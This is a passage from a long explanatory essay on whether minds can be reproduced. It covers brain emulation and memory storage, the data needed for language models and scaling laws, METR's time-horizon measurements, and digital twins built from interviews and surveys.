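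It is also unclear how well rules learned in one species would apply to another. Most worm neurons don't fire spikes, and Koene compares the worm's 302 highly specialised cells to 302 different brain regions. Zebrafish are closer to humans because they are vertebrates with spiking neurons, but human neurons could still follow different rules. Researchers would probably have to check the predictions on living human tissue, such as samples removed during surgery.

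Pooling data from many individuals makes this plan feasible. No single animal can provide everything a model needs, because recordings are short and one animal can take part in only so many experiments. The first worm connectome was also a composite of several animals, including a larva and a male. Schons expects generic emulations to come first because they can be built from pooled data.

Whether pooling erases an individual's characteristics depends on how modellers use the data. Suppose a synapse has a strength of 2 in one animal and 8 in another. A model that uses the average, 5, matches neither animal. But if the pooled data reveal a reliable rule linking a synapse's size to its strength, modellers can apply the rule to each animal's scan and recover both strengths. If a person's scan lacks information required by the rule, modellers would have to use a typical value instead, which would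 make the emulation a little less like that person.

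## What carries memory, learning and personality?

A personal emulation must start with the original person's memories and then change roughly as that person would have. Its builders need a scan that captures whatever stores the memories, and correct rules for how experience alters it. Most neuroscientists think long-term memories are stored mainly in the connections between neurons, but they disagree about what else a scan must capture and only partly understand the rules.

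### Changes that fade

The fastest and best understood changes in a brain are the millisecond swings in voltage that make neurons fire. Biophysicists have tested equations for ion channels against recordings since the 1950s, and the main open question is how much ion-channel detail an emulation needs.

Synapses also change temporarily, over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, in a process called short-term plasticity. A neuron that fires several times in quick succession can deplete the neurotransmitter packets that are ready for release. If each spike releases half of the remaining packets and none are replaced, the first spike releases 50% of the original supply, the second 25% and the third 12.5%. At other synapses, calcium builds up and makes each spike release more than the last. Both effects fade after a rest, and modellers can describe them with a few numbers per synapse.

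A model in which nothing else changes can't form a lasting memory. In Shiu and colleagues' fly model, for example, a disturbance to a neuron's voltage fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. After one second, the share that remains is

e^(−1000/20) = e^(−50) ≈ 2 × 10^(−22).

Neurons connected in a loop can hold information for longer by keeping each other active, but any interruption destroys the information. Once the activity dies down, an emulation with fixed synapses returns to its earlier state. It might still recall what the person knew before the scan, but it would forget each new conversation soon after it ended.

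Long-term memories don't depend on continuous brain activity. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, point out that people keep their memories after deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, in which surgeons cool a patient and stop the blood flow, and the brain can fall electrically silent. Something more durable than this activity must hold those memories. This is encouraging for emulation, because a scan of a dead brain can record only durable structure.

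### Changes that last

*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reviews the best-studied candidate, long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in a synapse's strength. Its counterpart, long-term depression, is a lasting decrease. The most studied form of LTP relies on a receptor that opens only when neurotransmitter binds to it while the receiving neuron's voltage is already raised. Calcium then flows in, and the size and timing of the calcium signal determine whether the synapse strengthens or weakens.

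In many experiments, the result depends on which neuron fires first. If the two spikes are Δt apart, a standard formula for the change in the synapse's strength, w, is:

Sending neuron fires first: Δw = A × e^(−Δt/τ)

Receiving neuron fires first: Δw = −B × e^(−Δt/τ)

A and B set the size of the change. τ is often around 20 milliseconds, in which case a gap of 100 milliseconds produces less than 1% of the maximum change.

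*Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes a very different rule in the hippocampus, where a single long surge of voltage in a dendrite can strengthen inputs that were active within seconds before or after it. Measuring the formula's three numbers would therefore not be enough for every synapse.

Even a single neuron can follow more than one rule for changing its synapses. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) studied neurons in the mouse cortex during learning. Synapses on the branches that rise towards the brain's surface tended to strengthen when their neighbours were active at the same time, while those on the branches around the cell's base tended to strengthen when they were active as the neuron fired. Blocking the neuron's spikes reduced strengthening at the base but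 did not affect the upper branches.

Such studies of living animals are valuable because much of the evidence comes from slices of brain tissue that researchers stimulated in precisely repeated patterns. Activity in a living brain is far more variable, and according to *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns*, it is unclear whether the findings from slices hold there.

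The rules also depend on a neuron's chemistry and recent history. LTP can last a few hours without new proteins. To last days, it requires new proteins, which the neuron can make near the synapse from genetic messages already there. Oswald Steward and three other neuroscientists won the 2026 Kavli Prize for work on this local production (Brodsky, 2026, *The discovery that changed how scientists think about memory*). For LTP to last weeks, the neuron also has to switch on genes. A weakly stimulated synapse can use proteins that the neuron made in response to strong stimulation elsewhere, sometimes hours before or after the weak stimulation. An accurate rule for one synapse may therefore need information about many others.

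Over days to weeks, neurons also grow and lose synapses. Abraham and colleagues report estimates of spine turnover in the cortex from 4% a month to 40% in eight days, partly because some imaging methods disturb the brain more than others. In one part of the mouse hippocampus, spines lasted one to two weeks on average. If they disappeared at random at that rate, only 1–12% would remain after 30 days. The hippocampus may hold many memories only until the cortex takes over. Many arrangements of synapses may also be able to produce the same memory, so individual synapses could come and go while the circuit keeps working.

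Inhibitory synapses have their own patterns of change. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* tracked them in mice for two weeks. Fear learning rearranged the synapses on dendrites and stabilized those at the start of the axon, where spikes begin.

### Are synapses the only store?

The evidence that synapses hold memories is strong. Abraham and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to weaken the spines that had strengthened while animals learned a movement, and the animals lost the skill. In another, researchers erased a learned fear by weakening inputs to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and brought it back by strengthening them again. When two fear memories shared some of the same neurons, changing the synapses for one left the other intact, which is hard to explain if the memory belongs to the neuron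 as a whole. The evidence is still incomplete, because Abraham and colleagues found very little sign that anyone could create a memory from nothing by setting synapses to the right strengths.

Other experiments suggest that memory doesn't depend on synaptic strength alone. In one, mice learned to fear a place and then received a drug that stops neurons from making proteins. They no longer showed the fear, and the LTP that researchers had found at certain synapses was gone. Yet the fear returned when the researchers used light to activate the neurons that had been active during training. Supporters of synaptic storage reply that the memory may have survived at synapses nobody checked, or in new connections rather than stronger ones.

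The most radical challenge to the idea that synapses store memory comes from experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia*. Researchers gave slugs electric shocks until they withdrew more strongly from a touch, then extracted RNA (the molecule that carries copies of genetic instructions) from their nervous systems. Untrained slugs that received this RNA also withdrew more strongly. The effect disappeared if the researchers blocked DNA methylation, the attachment of small chemical marks that influence which genes a cell uses. Abraham and colleagues call the result difficult, perhaps impossible, to reconcile with purely synaptic storage. But a stronger reflex is a very simple memory, and making sensory neurons generally more excitable could produce it. Some attempts to replicate 1960s reports of memory transfer in flatworms and rats also failed.

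DNA marks have a clear advantage as a memory store because they can last much longer than most synaptic proteins, whose half-lives are typically two to five days. Drugs that block methylation have also disrupted well-established memories in rats and *Aplysia*. The main objection is that a neuron has thousands of synapses, and nobody knows how marks in its nucleus could specify which of them to strengthen. The marks may instead help a neuron maintain changes, while the synapses record where those changes are. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* treats the conflict between the synaptic and molecular accounts as unresolved.

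The answer could greatly affect the amount of personal data. The human genome has about 28 million sites where methylation usually occurs. Recording one bit per site in every neuron would take

2.8 × 10^7 × 8.6 × 10^10 ≈ 2.4 × 10^18 bits,

or about 300 petabytes, several hundred times the size of the basic synapse file. Most marks are probably similar in neurons of the same type, so the personal share could be far smaller. But neither electron microscopy nor the usual antibody stains would reveal the pattern of marks along each neuron's DNA.

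### What a memory looks like under the microscope

In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the physical trace of a memory, or engram. They engineered mice so that neurons active around the time of fear conditioning produced a permanent label visible in an electron microscope. A week later they imaged blocks of hippocampus containing about 200,000 synapses each.

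The labelled neurons showed no strong preference for connecting with each other, as the principle that neurons that fire together wire together would suggest they should. They also had almost the same number of spines and axon terminals as their unlabelled neighbours. But more of their axon terminals contacted several spines at once, whether or not the cells on the other side had been active during the lesson. Some synapses were larger, and the labelled cells had more contact with astrocytes, which are support cells in a group called glia. In one of the two regions, the labelled neurons had also become harder to fire, a change that a wiring diagram wouldn't show.

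Results from other studies conflict with parts of this account. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* cites work that used fluorescent labels and found more and larger synapses between neurons active during the same fear lesson. *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1* (Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports fewer complex terminals of this kind after fear learning, in the same part of the hippocampus. The same group had earlier found that young mice formed a fear memory through LTP there, while old mice formed an equally good one by adding second inputs to existing spines. A program that learned to recognise memories in young brains might therefore miss them in old ones. This would be a problem for personal emulation, because most people who have their brains preserved will probably be old.

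### What neuroscientists think

A 2016 review claimed a "clear consensus" that specific groups of synapses store memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested this claim with a survey between August and October 2024. They invited researchers who had published on engrams and people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They received 33 responses from the first group (a 12.1% response rate) and 279 from the second (7.3%). Of these 312 people, 230 answered every required question.

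| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connections and their strengths, rather than molecular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could anyone, in principle, read a specific memory from a static map of a brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that a well-preserved brain retains enough information to decode at least some memories? | Median 41% |
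| How likely is it that such a brain could yield an emulation with the original's long-term memory behaviour, using recordings only from other members of the species? | Median 40% |
| How likely is it if researchers also recorded that individual's brain cells? | Median 62% |

The gap between the last two medians suggests that many respondents expect some of the necessary data to be personal and missing from a static scan. Answers to the question about decoding formed two clusters, one near 10% and another near 75%, which the median doesn't show. Respondents also tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them.

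They disagreed on the critical scale, the level of detail that a scan has to capture. Most thought a scan could ignore the arrangement of atoms within molecules, and nearly everyone thought it had to include structures about 500 nanometres across. A narrower majority thought it would also need the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. If that majority is right, a plain electron microscope scan would not be enough.

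The engram researchers were less optimistic about decoding, with a median of 30% against 50% for the conference group, but there were too few of them to be sure the difference was real. The survey also asked respondents to assume ideal preservation, which real deaths rarely allow. In *How likely is brain preservation to work?*, McKenzie concludes that sceptics mainly object that static structure alone isn't enough, and replies that memories and personality survive cardiac arrest. Their survival is good evidence that a physical record exists, but it doesn't show that a preserved brain keeps all of it or that anyone could interpret it. McKenzie, who works for an organisation that preserves brains, expects opinion to become more favourable.

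### What a connectome leaves out

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that a connectome wouldn't be enough to reproduce a mind. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) explains that emulation is attractive because it seems to require only a copy of the brain's working parts, without a full understanding of the brain. But differences below the level of the wiring diagram plainly affect people's psychology, so the diagram isn't detailed enough. Neuromodulators can silence a circuit or switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, and drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited within minutes, probably without changing the connectome.

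Mandelbaum sees two ways to respond. One is to accept that the important working parts are smaller than neurons, in which case emulation needs far more data and understanding than its supporters hoped. The other is to accept a biological theory of consciousness, on which only the right kind of living tissue can have experiences. An upload might then have no feelings, and so no desires, since wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Without desires, it might never do anything. On personality, Mandelbaum asks whether a sluggish copy of you would still be you if you were energetic.

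This is a good argument against relying on wiring alone, but a weaker one against emulation in general. Most participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop already expected to need more than wiring, and Zanichelli and colleagues include neuromodulation in their minimum standard. A model might also capture a neuromodulator's effects without tracking every molecule. It could track the chemical's concentration in each region, using data shared across people on how each type of neuron responds and personal data on how many receptors the person has. The argument about desire depends on a disputed theory of consciousness, which Mandelbaum doesn't claim to be true. Even if that theory is right, a model that reproduced the causes of a person's movements would still produce movements, whether or not it felt anything.

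Glia are harder to account for because their importance is unresolved, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. The extra contact with astrocytes that Uytiepo and colleagues found is one reason to take glia seriously, but their results don't show whether this contact stores information or merely helps active synapses function.

### Would slightly wrong rules change the person?

Small chemical changes can noticeably alter how people feel and learn. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, impair the formation of new memories, and common antidepressants change emotional responses. Lack of sleep disrupts learning. The evidence from small genetic differences is weaker. For example, studies of a common variant of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, have found small and inconsistent effects on thinking. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble the original person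 on a drug that never wears off. It might seem normal in its first conversation but become steadily less like the original as it learned.

Errors in the rules for changing synapse strength can accumulate. If a model made its synapses 0.1% too strong each day, they would be 1.001^365 ≈ 1.44 times their proper strength after a year and about 38 times after ten years. Real neurons have ways of preventing such runaway growth. For example, high activity can make further strengthening harder. An emulation would need those stabilising rules as well, and they would correct some errors in the other rules.

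However, brains tolerate a lot of damage, and many people can still talk and reason after losing large pieces of brain tissue to injury or surgery. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also cite a study in which spines on hippocampal neurons disappeared in the cold and grew back in the same places on rewarming. The tissue evidently kept some record of where the spines belonged, but a scan made while they were missing would have to capture that record to show where they had been.

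This tolerance makes it more likely that an emulation could work despite gaps in its scan. It is weaker evidence that an emulation could work despite errors in its rules, because the neurons that remain after an injury still follow the right rules, whereas a wrong rule could affect every synapse of a certain type. How accurate the rules need to be probably also depends on the emulation's purpose. A copy that only has to answer questions for an hour can tolerate much larger errors than one meant to live for decades.

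### The cost of measuring the rules

Most of the rules are probably shared data, so measuring them should be a one-off expense. An appendix to a 2026 forum memo gives a rough estimate of that expense. An AI model wrote most of the appendix, so its figures are at best a guide to the order of magnitude.

For each measurement, researchers would grow a neuron from stem cells, stimulate it in a chosen way, fix it after a chosen time and examine its molecules under a microscope. Fixing kills the neuron, so following a change over time means repeating the experiment with many similar neurons. According to the appendix's estimates, each measurement would cost $30–100 in materials and microscope time. With equipment included, a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. The larger programme would need about 6,000 microscopes to finish in a year. Growing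 the neurons takes one to three months, and more money would not shorten that time.

Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 types of neuron, and the rules depend on three conditions, such as the pattern of input, the level of dopamine and the time since the last activity. Testing ten values of each condition in every combination would take

1,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10^6 measurements.

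Two more conditions would raise the total to 10^8. A good theory could reduce these numbers by predicting most combinations from a few. Neurons in a dish may behave differently from neurons in a brain, so researchers would also have to check the resulting rules in living animals.

### Testing a copy when the original is gone

Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers can't ask the person and the copy the same questions afterwards. They would have to collect the test material while the person is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues' example of a program trained on someone's diary suggests a possible test. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the program would probably make something up, whereas a real emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

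A person could therefore record the answers to private questions before the scan and keep them hidden from the people building the emulation. Suppose there are 50 questions with four plausible answers each. Random guessing would get 12 or 13 right on average, and the chance of getting 30 or more is about one in six million. Some answers might be easy to guess for anyone of the same age and background, so a generic emulation should take the test too. If the personal emulation did much better, the extra knowledge would almost certainly have come from the scan.

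A memory test like this wouldn't show whether the copy has the person's character. Friends could judge that, and researchers could compare the copy's choices with decisions the person made in similar situations. The rules for learning are the hardest part to check. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between models that can learn over seconds, over days and over years. A copy might do well for days before going wrong, and after a few years, nobody could say exactly how the original would have changed.

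Researchers could test the method on animals before anyone uses it on a person. They could teach each of 20 mice a different route through a maze, scan their brains and see whether each emulation takes the route its mouse learned. Matching emulations to routes at random would get one of the 20 right on average. To test the learning rules, researchers could give the emulations new mazes and compare their progress with that of living mice from the same strain.

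A simpler test requires no emulation. Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025) is part of a journal club on the Memory Decoding Challenge, which asks researchers to read a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. If they could tell from a scan alone which route a mouse had learned, they would know the scan had preserved at least that memory. They could then blur the images or leave out certain molecules until decoding failed, to find out how much detail that kind of memory requires.

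## How much data does human-level AI need?

Behaviour-matching AI needs a great deal of text but no brain measurements. Open models released in 2026 trained on 10 to 48 trillion tokens. A child learns to speak from roughly a hundred-thousandth as many words, so current models probably use far more text than human-level ability requires.

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network, which means a long series of calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Developers first split the training text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the training software compares this prediction with the token that actually does. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its error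 is

error = −ln(p).

Suppose a sentence begins "The salmon swam up the" and continues with "river". If the model gave "river" a probability of 10%, the error is 2.3. At 20% it would be 1.6. The software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − η × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

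Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The software repeats this over the whole training set.

Nobody has to label the text, because the token that actually comes next is the right answer. Predicting it well takes more than grammar. To predict the number after "17 × 24 =", a model needs some way of multiplying, and to predict the culprit's name at the end of a detective story, it helps to have followed the clues.

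Training doesn't specify how the model should do any of this. When a chain and a fork of neurons produce the same recordings, someone copying a brain has to find out which is real, but someone who only wants the output can use either. Training has to find only one set of weights that works, and the number of such sets can be enormous. If a layer has 1,000 units, rearranging them along with their connections gives 1,000! (about 10^2,567) sets of weights that produce identical outputs. Other sets of weights use different methods, as two people might multiply 17 by 24 in different ways.

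The disadvantage is that a mechanism can fit the training examples but fail on unfamiliar ones, just as the imitation game gets the hidden levels wrong. Developers reduce this risk by training on more varied data.

### Learning from practice

After learning to predict text, a model can improve through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a separate specialist model for each of several areas, including mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. The company trained each specialist first on good examples, then with a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization.

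In this method, the model produces a group of answers to the same question, and a program or another model gives each answer a score, r. Training then adjusts the weights according to how each score compares with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the tasks can't be too far beyond its current ability.

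Finally, DeepSeek combined the specialists. A single model wrote its own answers, and training moved its predictions towards those of the relevant specialist.

Reinforcement learning produces new data because the model generates its own attempts at problems. If a model makes 100 attempts at each of 100,000 checkable problems, using 20,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 200 billion tokens. But a pass or fail mark carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, whereas ordinary text gives the model something to learn from at every token. This is one reason developers train models on text first.

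### Training sets in 2026

The companies with the strongest models generally keep the size of their training sets secret, but many developers of open models publish theirs. *Motif 3* (2026), *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and the DeepSeek report all give totals, and Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, gives them for its MiMo models. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) gives an older figure, for Meta's Llama 3. One token of English text takes up about four bytes.

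| Model | Training tokens | Approximate size as text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 60 terabytes |
| Solar Open 2 | 10 trillion | 40 terabytes |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | Over 60 terabytes |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 27 trillion | 110 terabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 130 terabytes |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 | 48 trillion | Up to 190 terabytes |

Token counts are only roughly comparable. Motif's tokens can span several words, so its 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion if the text were split by other developers' methods. MiMo-V2.5 also handles images and sound, so its 48 trillion tokens are probably not all text.

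DeepSeek's total is probably a fair guide to how much data a nearly leading model needs, because the company estimated that its best model was three to six months behind the strongest closed models at reasoning.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the world's stock of public human text amounts to about 300 trillion training tokens, or about 1.2 petabytes, after excluding poor-quality text and allowing for good text to be used more than once. The 90% confidence interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The paper predicts that developers will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if training sets keep growing at the same pace. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens are about 11% of the central estimate.

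Private text could add to this. Educating Silicon's rough guess for private computer code is 20 trillion tokens, about 25 times its figure for public code.

### The scaling law and its limits

For several years developers planned their models around a formula known as a scaling law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation to the results:

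L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the average error per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the cost of having too few weights, and the third is the cost of having too little text. For the team's own model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

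L ≈ 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Other researchers later got somewhat different constants from the same experiments, but it is clear that more data keeps helping, by less and less. Halving the third term takes about 12 times as much text. If the formula still held for today's much larger training sets, going from 33 trillion tokens to the full 300 trillion would reduce that term only from 0.067 to 0.036.

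Hoffmann and colleagues also calculated how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more text, and found that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per weight. Developers now often use far more tokens per weight, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the company's two models, has 284 billion weights and trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 113 per weight.

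The equation treats all tokens alike, but developers have found large gains from choosing them well. The Solar team narrowed a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion, favouring high-quality or rare text. For the same number of training tokens, the new mixture gave better results than the team's previous one.

Models can also learn from other models. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on a user's own device, which learned mostly from a larger model, Muse Spark. Ordinary text shows only the token that came next. Muse Spark also supplied its scores for the 256 most likely tokens, so the small model could learn, for example, that "stream" would have been nearly as good as "river". Later in training, the small model's developers added artificial demonstrations of how to complete tasks with software tools.

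Reinforcement learning makes a bigger difference to the question of running out of text. L measures how well a model predicts what people have already written, and a model that gets better at proving theorems through practice may not get better at predicting web text. For skills learned this way, developers are limited by the supply of good tasks, reliable checkers and computing power. The stock of human text still matters for the general knowledge that models bring to those tasks.

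### A child's hundred million words

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) cites an estimate that a 13-year-old has encountered about 100 million words, or about 21,000 a day. Those 100 million words would fill roughly half a gigabyte as text. The paper also describes children as receiving three to four orders of magnitude less language than typical models, but its own figures give a larger gap. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times the child's total. The ratio for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about 250,000.

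In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, teams try to train good language models on no more text than a child might encounter. The two main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words, from sources such as speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) explains that the organisers want cheaper training methods and models similar enough to people that researchers can study human learning by experimenting on them. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

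*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports results for four models trained on 100 million words:

| Test | What the model has to do | Score from guessing | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Pick the grammatical sentence from a nearly identical pair | 50% | 74–78% |
| COMPS | Match things with their properties | 50% | 53–58% |
| EWoK | Use basic knowledge of the world | 50% | 52–55% |
| Entity tracking | Keep track of what is where as a text describes changes | 20% | 16–22% |

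The models learned a lot of grammar but did little better than guessing on the other tests. A teenager who has heard the same number of words knows far more about the world. The models even have one advantage in this comparison, since *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the standard tracks allow ten passes through the text.

These four models are small and come from a single study, so their results aren't an upper limit on what a model could learn from 100 million words. Better methods help. Two of the four learned how to split words into pieces, and scored three to four points higher on grammar than the two that used a fixed method. The winner of one 2025 track trained by filling in hidden words, with the choice of words changing as training went on. No such improvement has come close to closing the gap with children on knowledge of the world.

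Evolution may explain part of this gap. The genome is far too small to contain a modern training set, but it can encode effective learning rules and a tendency to pay attention to faces and voices. A short set of instructions could make a learner much more efficient, just as a small change to a training program can improve a huge model.

Children also learn from their other senses. A common estimate is that each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. Over 13 years with 14 waking hours a day, that comes to

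10^7 × 2.4 × 10^8 seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits,

or about 300 terabytes per eye, more than twice the size of DeepSeek's training text. By this measure children receive plenty of data. Most of it is highly repetitive, however, and children who are blind from birth still learn to talk and reason well, so the number of bytes can't be the whole explanation. It may matter more that children can act on the world and see what happens. A child who wants to know whether a cup will break can drop it, or ask somebody.

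Nobody knows how much each of these factors contributes, but children show that a learner with the right starting point can learn from far less language than current models use. Developers don't need that efficiency where data are plentiful, though they may need it for skills that people have rarely recorded.

### What this training has achieved

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. Then it runs AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve to their success rates. The curve has roughly this form:

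P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the system's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If k were 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities AI needs for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Their update added much longer tasks and found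 that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The trend seems more reliable than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but plausible errors in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

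METR measures time horizons mostly on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job that takes a person 8 hours. The people timed on these tasks are skilled but new to each one, so an employee who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. At an 80% success rate, horizons projected from the chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the projections rely on scores from other tests. But according to Newsroom America, OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

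AI does less well when success depends on judgment. Newsroom America describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the best recent evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### Skills with less recorded data

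The results are uneven partly because some kinds of work leave more usable records than others. Programmers store their code, their corrections and often their tests. An AI developer can collect these records cheaply, and a computer can use the tests to check millions of new attempts.

Physical work leaves much poorer records. A plumbing manual explains how to tighten a joint, and a video shows the plumber's hands moving, but neither records how hard the plumber pushed or how the pipe felt just before it slipped. Developers can collect such data with sensors or robots, but only in real time. A robot that repeats a one-minute task without stopping makes 1,440 attempts a day, and someone may have to reset the objects after each one. Simulated practice is much faster, but it helps only if the simulated objects bend, slide and break as real ones do.

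Some office work has a similar problem. METR points out that employees rely on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. A manager may not learn for two years whether hiring someone was a good decision, and even then can't know how the other candidates would have done. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts with clear results, but a career might provide only a few dozen decisions of this kind.

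For these skills, developers can make new recordings, build better simulations or find methods that learn from fewer examples.

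## Can a person be reproduced from behaviour alone?

Developers can also use machine learning to imitate one particular person. They give a language model a record of what the person has said or done, then instruct it to respond as that person would. The best of these programs match many of the person's opinions. They do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, and they can't recover a memory that left no trace in the record.

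### Agents built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans who roughly represented the country's adults for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions, using a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To build an "agent", the team put one person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

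The people and their agents then took the same tests. These included 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and behaviour, as well as a personality questionnaire and five economic games played for money. People don't always answer the same question the same way, so the participants repeated the tests two weeks later. They gave the same survey answer 81.25% of the time, and the agents matched their original answers 68.85% of the time. The team divided one figure by the other:

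normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

This score is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing would score 0.33 on the same scale, and an agent given only the person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71. The interview therefore closed about half of the gap between that agent's score and the person's own consistency.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and also tried adding people's answers to other survey questions.

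| What the model received | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Basic demographics and politics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| For comparison, the person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The combined version closed about 65% of the gap. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one question in ten, and gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four more in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

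The prompted agents did worse on the economic games, where none of them predicted people's choices better than assuming that everyone made the average choice. The interviews didn't help. What people said about themselves predicted their other self-reports well, but was a poor predictor of what they would do with money at stake.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that these tests compare only recorded answers. Nobody who knew the participants talked to the agents, and nobody checked whether an agent still resembled its participant years later.

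### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

Other researchers build "digital twins" from surveys instead of interviews. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 500 questions from each of 2,058 Americans, who took an average of 2.4 hours to complete them. Topics included personality, reasoning and economic preferences. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the twins were 71.7% accurate in the first tests, or about 88% as accurate as the people themselves on a retest. But they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for.

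Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, set a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article, and gave each twin the same questions. They measured accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (average error / range of the scale).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. The team also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which shows how well the twins captured differences between people. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean the twins captured none of those differences.

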